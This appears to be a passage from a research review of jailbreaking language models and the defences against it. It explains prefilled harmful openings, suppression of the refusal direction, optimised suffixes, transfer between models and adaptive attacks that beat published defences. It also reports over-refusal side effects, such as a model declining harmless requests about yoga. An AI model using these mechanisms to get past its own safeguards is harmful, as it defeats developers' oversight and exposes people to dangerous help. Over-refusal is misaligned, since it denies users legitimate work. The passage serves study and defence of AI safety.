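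The chance that a model answers a request it was trained to refuse is the chance that its first token is compliant, multiplied by the chance that it goes on to answer after that token. Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If the first factor is 1/1,000 and the second is 0.9, a plain request almost never gets the answer, but a wrapper that ensures the reply starts with a compliant token gets it nine times in ten.

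Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after the first few tokens of a reply. People who write example replies do not write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only replies that the model itself produces, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening that could be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training can succeed by changing only the first tokens, because a base model already tends to stay consistent with its own opening.

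Qi's team tested this consequence by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer. The Llama-2 chat model then gave harmful content in 42% of cases after five such tokens and in 57% after forty. A visitor to a chatbot's website cannot write the start of its reply, although some APIs have allowed it, including Anthropic's in 2024. A wrapper instead has to make a compliant opening more likely, as the instruction to open agreeably did in the 2023 experiments.

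The same result can happen by chance. A model sometimes doesn't open with its usual refusal, and then continues from whatever it wrote instead. Shallow training therefore helps explain why retrying sometimes works.

### Training that goes deeper

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to show the model what it never sees in ordinary training. Each of their "safety recovery examples" contained a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They trained the Llama-2 chat model further on 256 of these, mixed with harmless instructions that the original model had answered, so that it would not lose its usefulness. The objective was to minimise

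α × E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where r is the refusal, h₁…hₖ is the start of the harmful answer, and x′ and y′ are a harmless instruction and its reply. E stands for the average over the examples. The researchers set α to 0.2. They made k zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise chose it at random between 1 and 100.

The extra training raised the divergence at later positions, as intended, and the model resisted several attacks better.

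| Attack on the Llama-2 chat model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied random-sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied random-sampling settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

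Usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, the share of replies that a judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, that comparison uses ordinary instructions, so it would probably miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The gains were proportionally smallest against optimised strings, which are short runs of apparent nonsense that a program has tuned to defeat refusals. These still worked nearly one time in five. Deeper training evidently removed one weakness but not everything these strings exploit.

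Later methods have extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, averaged over three models. In *SAVeR²* (2026), training a reasoning model for safety produced a divergence that stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, but low on general ones.

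Reasoning doesn't automatically remove the weakness, though. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work on reasoning models with poor safety training. Many of these models correctly identified a harmful prompt and leaned towards refusal through most of their reasoning, but the internal measure of refusal dropped sharply just before the answer began. Long reasoning may not help much if the reply still depends on its last few tokens.

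### A direction for refusal

While research on shallow alignment looks at what a model writes, other researchers have looked for the signal that tips it towards refusal before it writes anything. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space.

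Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction barely changed most scores on general tests, so refusal seems to be largely separate from what the models know.

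Refusals of requests about fraud, weapons and defamation all depended on this direction. A wrapper that reduces the signal would therefore weaken refusal on every subject, even if it contained nothing about the subject.

Arditi's team saw this happen in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions through it three times: alone, with a random string attached, and with an optimised string attached. The refusal signal stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of a harmless instruction with the optimised one. The parts of the network that normally contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the optimised string. The team studied only one such string on one model, and did not claim to fully explain how it worked.

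Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 10,000 optimised strings for each of four open models. They defined a string's "push" on a request as

push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

where v is the refusal direction, a is the model's activation for the request alone, a′ is its activation with the string attached, and the brackets measure how far an activation extends along v. Strings with a bigger push generally worked on more requests, and requests with a weaker refusal signal to begin with were easier to unlock. The subject hardly mattered. How closely a new request resembled the one a string was made for explained less than 5% of the variation in success, and some strings failed on their original request while working on others.

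This fits the earlier picture, in which a wrapper multiplies the odds of an answer by some amount and succeeds wherever safety training has left a smaller margin. However, the evidence comes from nonsense strings tested on models with at most 13 billion weights, and a role-play story written by a person may work differently.

Later work has also found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the model lacked an ability. The directions differed, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core, with additions specific to each kind of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues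 found families of directions that could each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

### One weakness or several?

If every jailbreak worked by lowering the same signal, a detector trained on some of them should also catch the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts, roughly 300 for each of 35 methods, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They then trained probes on a model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

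Half of the training examples were successful jailbreaks and half were not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When tested on new attempts that used methods from their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. So even before the model writes a word, its activations carry a good deal of information about whether a jailbreak will work.

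The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The exception was a model from the French company Mistral with no explicit safety training, which had averages between 74% and 79%. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, and that many of these features do not correspond to simple directions.

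They also checked that the probes had found causes and not just correlates. Using the most effective type of probe to adjust the activations, they cut the share of plain harmful requests that the models answered from 21% to about 5%. Adjusting them in the opposite direction nearly doubled the original share.

The failure on unfamiliar methods is good evidence against a single signal that a simple probe can detect, but it doesn't prove that the methods have nothing in common. Kirch's team acknowledged that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not capture. Accuracy is also a harsh measure here, because a probe might rank attempts by a new method correctly and still score badly if its threshold between success and failure is in the wrong place.

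Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They started with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven open models. For each effective type, they calculated the average change it made to a model's activations. On the four models that were easier to jailbreak, these changes were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Reversing the change made by one type also blocked most of the others. On Vicuna 13B, previously successful jailbreaks then worked about 2% of the time on average, compared with 66% after a random change of the same size.

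Part of the jailbreaks' shared effect was to make the request look less harmful to the model. When the researchers removed this component from the reversal, 48% of the jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B succeeded, up from 2%. Removing it made almost no difference on another model, MPT 7B. The jailbreaks that reduced apparent harmfulness most also didn't have the highest success rates. The researchers therefore call this reduction a central mechanism but not the only one.

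This result has two limitations. The experiment left out Base64, a similar cipher, and jailbreaks spread over several turns, which are among the most likely to work differently. Blocking a jailbreak also doesn't show how it worked. The yoga example shows that a strong enough push towards refusal makes a model refuse almost anything, so a correction could stop a jailbreak without undoing what the jailbreak did.

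The two studies can be reconciled because they asked different questions. Kirch and colleagues asked what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones, while Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery asked what successful types have in common. Many different prompts could lead by different routes to the same late change, a weaker refusal signal. An encoded request may never register as harmful. An instruction about how to reply may make refusal less likely even though the harmfulness remains plain, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. These two routes correspond roughly to mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Shallow alignment creates a third route once the reply has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness can grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing it.

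The best reading of the evidence therefore seems to be that different jailbreaks reach a partly shared weakness by different routes. This would explain why the same jailbreak wrapper can work for requests on so many subjects, and why training a model to resist role-play jailbreaks does little to stop those that use a cipher.

### Why a jailbreak works on another company's model

Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that strings optimised to jailbreak open models also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude. This was surprising because the companies had trained their models separately and kept the weights secret.

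*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models to find out why jailbreaks transfer between models. Two things predicted whether a jailbreak would transfer: how strongly it worked on the first model, and how similar the two models' internal representations were, measured on harmless prompts.

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as similar safety training. To test this, the researchers made pairs of models more alike by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's replies to harmless instructions. They didn't train the student on the teacher's replies to harmful requests, and they included the student's own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards. In one pair, with a Google model as teacher and an Alibaba model as student, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Scores above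 0.5 were rare even among the original models.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The student had learned nothing about the teacher's refusals, so the increase most likely came from the greater overall similarity. One version of the abstract says that similarity "causally increases transfer", while the conference version says "systematically". "Systematically" is more cautious and the better choice, because imitation changes much about a model besides the measured similarity.

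Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why a prompt can transfer even when two models' internal numbers look quite different. Imagine two models that give the same output for every input but arrange their activations differently, as if one set were a rotated copy of the other. Any text that jailbreaks the first will jailbreak the second, because their outputs are the same by definition. A change made directly to the activations of the first will usually do little to the second, because the same numbers now point somewhere else. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model, relative to the first, is about

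√(2 / πH)

With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1%.

Real models do not give identical outputs, so prompts transfer imperfectly. When Gupta and colleagues optimised strings on two open models at a time and tried them on 14 others, a single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Transfer appeared stronger between models built on the same underlying language model. Attacks on the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer, as the theory predicts. Different companies' models mainly share what they learned from similar text about how language continues, and prompts act on that shared learning.

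Shallow alignment may be part of what these models share. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared how well different attacks transferred between models. The best averaged about 43%, and the survey attributes its success to the way models continue from certain opening words. That tendency comes from pretraining, so any company's model will have this weakness if its safety training is shallow.

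Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that strings made for a Llama model transferred better to a Qwen model, which was easier to jailbreak, than Qwen's strings did to Llama. A similar imbalance would help explain why the best ChatGPT prompts of 2023 worked so well on models with weaker safeguards.

In the 20-model study, prompts that gave the model a persona also transferred far more often than ciphers did. The study suggests that a persona relies on an understanding of language that all the models share, while a cipher relies on the quirks of one. But Claude v1.3 had shown the reverse in 2023, when the persona prompt AIM failed completely and Base64 sometimes worked. Anthropic's training against role play probably explains why AIM failed, and Base64 depended on Claude's ability to read the encoding, which many small open models may lack. Whether a jailbreak transfers therefore depends on a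 model's training and capability as well as the representations it shares with other models.

### How far this applies to commercial chatbots

These studies looked inside open models, most of them small and several dating from 2023 or 2024, but not inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they considered these models' safety training the closest to that of leading commercial models, which was reasonable at the time. Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for the best proprietary models or for later models.

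The general mechanisms probably carry over from open models to commercial ones, which also learn from enormous amounts of text before they learn to refuse, and also write one token at a time. Prompts developed on open models have worked on commercial models too, which would be unlikely if the two had nothing in common.

The size of each weakness varies between models. Even in 2023, the instruction to open agreeably worked on some requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3. *JailBound* (2026) found that jailbreaks from an open model transferred least to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, with Google's Gemini models in the middle. A success rate measured on Llama-2 is therefore weak evidence of the rate on a current commercial model.

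A commercial chatbot may also have filters that an open model on a researcher's computer lacks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* recommends such external safeguards because stronger refusal training cannot remove the similarity between models that lets jailbreaks transfer. A separate classifier can still block a jailbreak that transfers from another model, and the developer can update the classifier without retraining the chatbot.

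## 2024–2025: training models to resist jailbreaks

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can collect examples of it, use a language model to write many variants, and retrain the chatbot or one of its filters on them. The developer then checks that the chatbot still answers harmless requests.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such a patch works. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, retrained an input filter rather than the chatbot, though a developer could use the same training data for either. They chose six jailbreaking methods, including invented scenarios, ciphers, and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each method, they also prepared a variant that they left out of the training data, such as a different cipher.

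The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each method. A language model then tried 1,000 times to imitate each example by applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on these imitations and on harmless messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. They set the filter's threshold so that the system would refuse about as often as before.

Averaged over three chatbots, the patch cut the success rate of the original methods, which the filter had trained on, by 99.6% (more than 240-fold). It cut the success rate of the unseen variants by 93.6% (about 15-fold). Using the imitations lowered the average success rate across original attacks and variants together from 12% to 1.3%.

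The team also tried a cruder patch, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the known jailbreaks. It worked well on the original attacks, but its effectiveness dropped far more on the variants than the retrained filter's did.

A variant can get past a patch because the patch doesn't remove whatever made the jailbreak work. Training on one more cipher, for instance, leaves the model able to read all the others. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole". They also give the objective that training would ideally minimise:

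E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here x is a request, y is the right response, f is the model and L measures its error. T is the set of all rewritings of a request that leave the right response unchanged. Ideally, developers would find the rewriting of each request that causes the largest error and train the model to respond correctly to it. But nobody can list every rewriting in T for human language, so developers train on the ones they know about.

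Peng and colleagues' result is probably somewhat optimistic. They fixed the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could watch what the patched filter blocks and adjust. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful reply after sending it, and patching can't begin until that happens. The patch raised refusals of harmless messages only slightly, but the filter had been trained on messages from the same collection as the test messages.

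The more ambitious approach is to train a model to resist jailbreaks nobody has reported yet, as well as known ones. Developers and outside researchers tried at least four versions of this in 2024 and 2025.

### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that many attacks succeed because a model gives all text much the same authority, whoever wrote it. They wanted models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over web pages and the output of other tools.

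The researchers taught the model this ranking with two kinds of example. When the instructions agreed, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts at different levels, and the model learned to reply as it would have to the whole request. When the instructions conflicted, the model learned to reply as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if that was not possible.

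The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained without these examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved the most, by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, even though the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data.

The reason for this gain is unclear. The tests placed the jailbreaks in the system prompt, which the hierarchy ranks highest, so the gain can't come only from ranking users below developers. The model may have learned more generally to resist text that tries to change its rules. That would fit one of the side effects, since the model also refused harmless requests more often when they came inside a jailbreak wrapper. Claude v1.3 and the patched GPT-3.5 of November 2023 had done the same.

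The hierarchy is a limited defence against jailbreaks because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a jailbreak often doesn't contradict any earlier instruction. It works against the model's training instead, and ranking messages does little to prevent that. The hierarchy is better suited to stopping prompt injection and users who try to override a business's own rules.

OpenAI put a version of it into o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, because programmers could now add their own standing instructions through the API. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) describes a test in which the system prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away an answer. o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time, compared with 33% for the older GPT-4o. In simpler conflicts between two messages, however, o1 obeyed the higher-ranking one only 78% to 80% of the time. When the attempt to extract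 a phrase forbidden by the system prompt came in the programmer's instructions, o1 withheld the phrase 70% of the time, less often than GPT-4o (82%).

Progress since then seems modest. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from June 2026, found no published training method that used more than three or four levels of instruction priority.

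### Circuit breakers

Refusal training makes a model unlikely to start a harmful answer, but often leaves it able to continue one. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the continuation instead. They trained the model so that the activations that normally accompany a harmful answer would become useless for producing it. The reply should then break down or become a refusal, whatever prompt started it.

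The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, correct refusals. At step s of S, the training minimises

α(1 − s/2S) × max(0, cos(a, a′)) + α(s/2S) × ‖b − b′‖

where a and a′ are the activations of the original model and the model in training on harmful text, and b and b′ are their activations on the other set. The first term pushes a′ away from a until the two are at right angles, at which point the cosine is zero and the push stops. The second term penalises any change on text the model should handle as before. All the weight starts on the first term, and by the end the two terms have equal weight.

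For models with strong refusals, the researchers kept harmful answers in the training data but removed the requests that had prompted them. This trained the model to react to the answer itself, so the circuit breaker would still work after a jailbreak got past the refusal.

They tested the method on two small open models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. The last row gives the percentage of ordinary user messages that each model refused.

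| Test | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Optimised string | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Prompts revised repeatedly by another model | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
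| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary messages refused | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Supplying the start of an answer had been the clearest way to exploit shallow safety training, and here it almost stopped working. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. But in both models, the improvement was proportionally smallest against prompts that another model repeatedly revised based on earlier replies, the method closest to how a determined person works.

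The protection also depended on which kinds of harm the training data covered. When the researchers trained models on one category at a time, the models resisted best in that category and closely related ones. A developer using circuit breakers therefore needs examples of the kinds of answer it wants to prevent, though it doesn't have to anticipate every jailbreak.

### Reasoning about written rules

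Most safety training shows a model examples of good replies, and the model has to infer the policy from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the policy directly. OpenAI used this method for o1 and its successors.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives this model prompts together with the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before replying. A second model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the first model on the filtered results, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the policy scores the replies.

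Reasoning before answering should help models resist jailbreaks. An encoded request may look nothing like the harmful requests in safety training, but if the model decodes it while reasoning, the plain-language version will look more like them. In OpenAI's published example, o1 decodes a request, identifies the attempt to trick it, and refuses. Reasoning may also weaken jailbreaks that dictate how a reply should open, because the model writes a lot of other text first.

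o1's results were better than GPT-4o's on most of OpenAI's tests. On a difficult set of harmful requests, it avoided unsafe replies 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, 94% against 92%. On harmless prompts that combined text and images the improvement was dramatic, from 48% answered to 96%, although the share of safe replies to harmful ones slipped from 99% to 96%. OpenAI also reported significant gains on four collections of known jailbreaks.

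o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, however, so these figures can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. Nor do they show whether the reasoning itself made the difference.

### Does the reasoning make the difference?

Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, isolated the effect of reasoning by varying how long the same models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned. Some tests had an unambiguous right behaviour, such as solving a sum correctly while an attacker's text tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without training against those attacks.

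For requests for harmful help, however, more reasoning did not reliably reduce an attacking program's success. The program often found wordings that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Even human reviewers often disagreed about whether a reply gave general information or usable help. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't close a loophole in it. This evidence suggests that reasoning helps a model more with recognizing disguised requests than with deciding borderline ones.

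*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* is more sceptical. In it, Princeton researchers gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. A probe that read the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would eventually refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the rest included arguments for and against.

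The researchers also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Usually, between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome either way. Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three became more willing to answer both, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

The researchers point out that many prompts are easy to classify, so an early decision can still be a good one. Training on reasoned examples could also help a model recognise a violation before it starts to reason. But the on-off comparison directly tested whether thinking improves safety decisions, and for these models it mostly didn't. They are far smaller than OpenAI's commercial models, which may use their reasoning better.

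Two other studies suggest that reasoning builds on the resistance a model already has. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a model that reads images gained little from extra reasoning until researchers hardened the component that processes the images. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share shrank as the attacks grew more complex.

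Longer reasoning can also help an attacker who can read it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) confirmed that extra reasoning made several open models more robust when it stayed hidden, but found that it consistently made them less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. ChatGPT showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full text.

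### Judging the answer instead of the request

If a model guesses the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse, a good excuse can easily mislead it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

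The OpenAI team's alternative, which the company used for GPT-5, judges what the reply would enable someone to do. It keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give only general information that stays within the policy, or decline with an explanation and a safer suggestion. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply receives the reward

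r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A minor violation loses only part of the reward. A bare refusal is safe but scores poorly for helpfulness, say 0.1, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative might score 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to look for something safe it can say.

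With this approach, an invented excuse should help a jailbreak less if the model focuses on the content of its answer, and a jailbreak that partly succeeds may get a vaguer reply. The policy still accounts for stated intentions and requires the model to refuse if a user openly announces a plan to cause harm.

The researchers compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

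GPT-5 was a stronger model in general, so the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. The version trained on safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent but about as safe as the other version on malicious ones, so much of GPT-5's gain on malicious prompts probably came from its other improvements. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%.

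However, these prompts came from ordinary users, and the study did not test the method against a collection of jailbreaks. Its advantage against deliberately disguised requests is plausible but largely unmeasured. The general idea has spread anyway. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had reported a similar preference for replies that are both safe and helpful when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and alternatives.

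### Refusing too much

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too. Circuit breakers, for example, raised Llama 3's refusals of ordinary messages from 2.2% to 6.2%, or about 40,000 extra refusals per million messages. If one message in a thousand were harmful, that million would include 1,000 harmful messages. Even if the training prevented every harmful answer, it would cause about 40 unnecessary refusals for each one. That could be acceptable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for preventing an insult.

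A small drop in scores on general tests of ability doesn't show that a defence does little harm to a model's usefulness, because the model may also refuse more harmless requests. Nurses, security engineers and others whose work sounds alarming are the most likely to meet these refusals.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, from June 2026, tested several recently published defences for reasoning models. Those that changed only how the model ran either had little effect or reduced harmful answers while making the model refuse more harmless prompts. Those that retrained the model reduced harmful answers further but also increased refusals of harmless prompts by more. The researchers had chosen difficult prompts because the models handled the standard harmful ones almost perfectly, so the increase in refusals may be smaller in everyday use.

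o1 and GPT-5 each improved on their predecessors in both safety and helpfulness, so the trade-off isn't fixed for all time. A more capable model can draw the line between harmful and harmless requests more accurately. For any given model, however, a developer in a hurry can nearly always block a new jailbreak by refusing more of everything that resembles it.

### Attacks designed against the defence

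Most of the results above come from testing defences against attacks that predate them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests are misleading because a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it. A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks by learning what those attacks look like. Many researchers had used examples from similar lists to design their defences.

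The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. They used automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised it, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks had near-zero success rates in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against circuit breakers, they succeeded 100% of the time on requests from the benchmark Zou and colleagues had used. Peng and colleagues had noted in 2024 that people publicly broke that defence within hours of its release.

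Human attackers did better than the programs. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively beat every defence. Only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed for a defence to count as beaten, but a popular chatbot also faces many attackers, any one of whom might find a jailbreak.

Only two of the 12 defences in the study, circuit breakers and an optimised system prompt, were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. Most of the others were meant to stop prompt injection. The team did not test deliberative alignment or safe completions. It also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Even so, the result is strong evidence against trusting any low attack success rate measured only with old attacks, including rates that companies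 publish for their own models.

Nasr and colleagues suggest that training would have to include the search for new attacks. In the formula from Zaremba and colleagues, the developer would search again for the worst rewriting after each change to the model, instead of using a list prepared beforehand. This kind of training has made image recognition models robust, but only against the types of attack that the search covered.

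A defender can reply that a defence needn't be unbreakable to be useful. Nasr and colleagues partly agree in the case of filters, which they say can still block unsophisticated attacks. A defence that makes a jailbreak take a month instead of an afternoon will deter most people, and the extra attempts give developers more chances to detect the attack through account monitoring.

This reply is weaker for a jailbreak that people can share, because only the person who finds it has to do the search. Suppose finding one takes 100 hours and people use it 10,000 times before the developer patches it. That works out to 36 seconds of searching per use. Making the search take ten times as long raises this to only six minutes. If the developer also patches the jailbreak after 100 uses, it rises to ten hours. Stronger training therefore helps much more when the developer can find and patch jailbreaks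 quickly. If someone keeps a jailbreak private, the developer can't patch it until its monitoring catches that person using it, so the difficulty of the search is the main protection.

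## 2025–2026: filters that watch the conversation

Developers train a chatbot both to help the user and to decide when not to, and many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between these two goals. They train a separate classifier only to recognise dangerous content, and can retrain it or add another without changing the chatbot, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A classifier that reads replies has a further advantage because, however the user disguises a request, a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form that the user can recover.

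Classifiers cost money to run, though, and they block some harmless messages. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore concentrated at first on the gravest misuse, above all biological and chemical weapons. Such subjects may also be easier to guard, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because the restricted details have fewer harmless uses. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models.)

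### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but restricts help with acquiring or purifying certain dangerous chemicals. Sharma and colleagues call the list of permitted subjects essential for limiting needless refusals.

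A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software translates and paraphrases this material and puts it inside known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. When the researchers change the rules, they can generate a new set of examples. *Rapid Response* built its patches from variations of a known jailbreak. This method starts from the subject matter instead, so a classifier can learn to recognize a dangerous answer whatever prompt produced it.

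The researchers train two language models, an input classifier and an output classifier, on the examples. The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

The output classifier has a harder task, since it must judge a reply that the chatbot hasn't finished. For a reply of T tokens, its training minimises

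λ × N + Σₖ L(y, pₖ)

where the sum runs over every position k from 1 to T. The label y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, pₖ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading k tokens, and L is a penalty that grows as pₖ moves away from y. N is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which the researchers include, with weight λ, to steady the training.

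The formula applies the label of the whole reply to every part of it, so it penalises the classifier for giving low scores to the harmless first words of a harmful answer. In use, however, a single high score ends the reply, whatever the later scores would be. The researchers therefore gradually replaced pₖ during training with the highest probability so far, so that the classifier can keep its scores low until the text becomes suspicious.

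### The first contest

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 were active. They knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks. The "over 3,000 hours" in their abstract is near the low end of their plausible range.

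The participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Most of the better results exploited how answers were graded. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed innocent, and others got very long replies that earned points through length. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. None of the successful attempts used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unguarded models.

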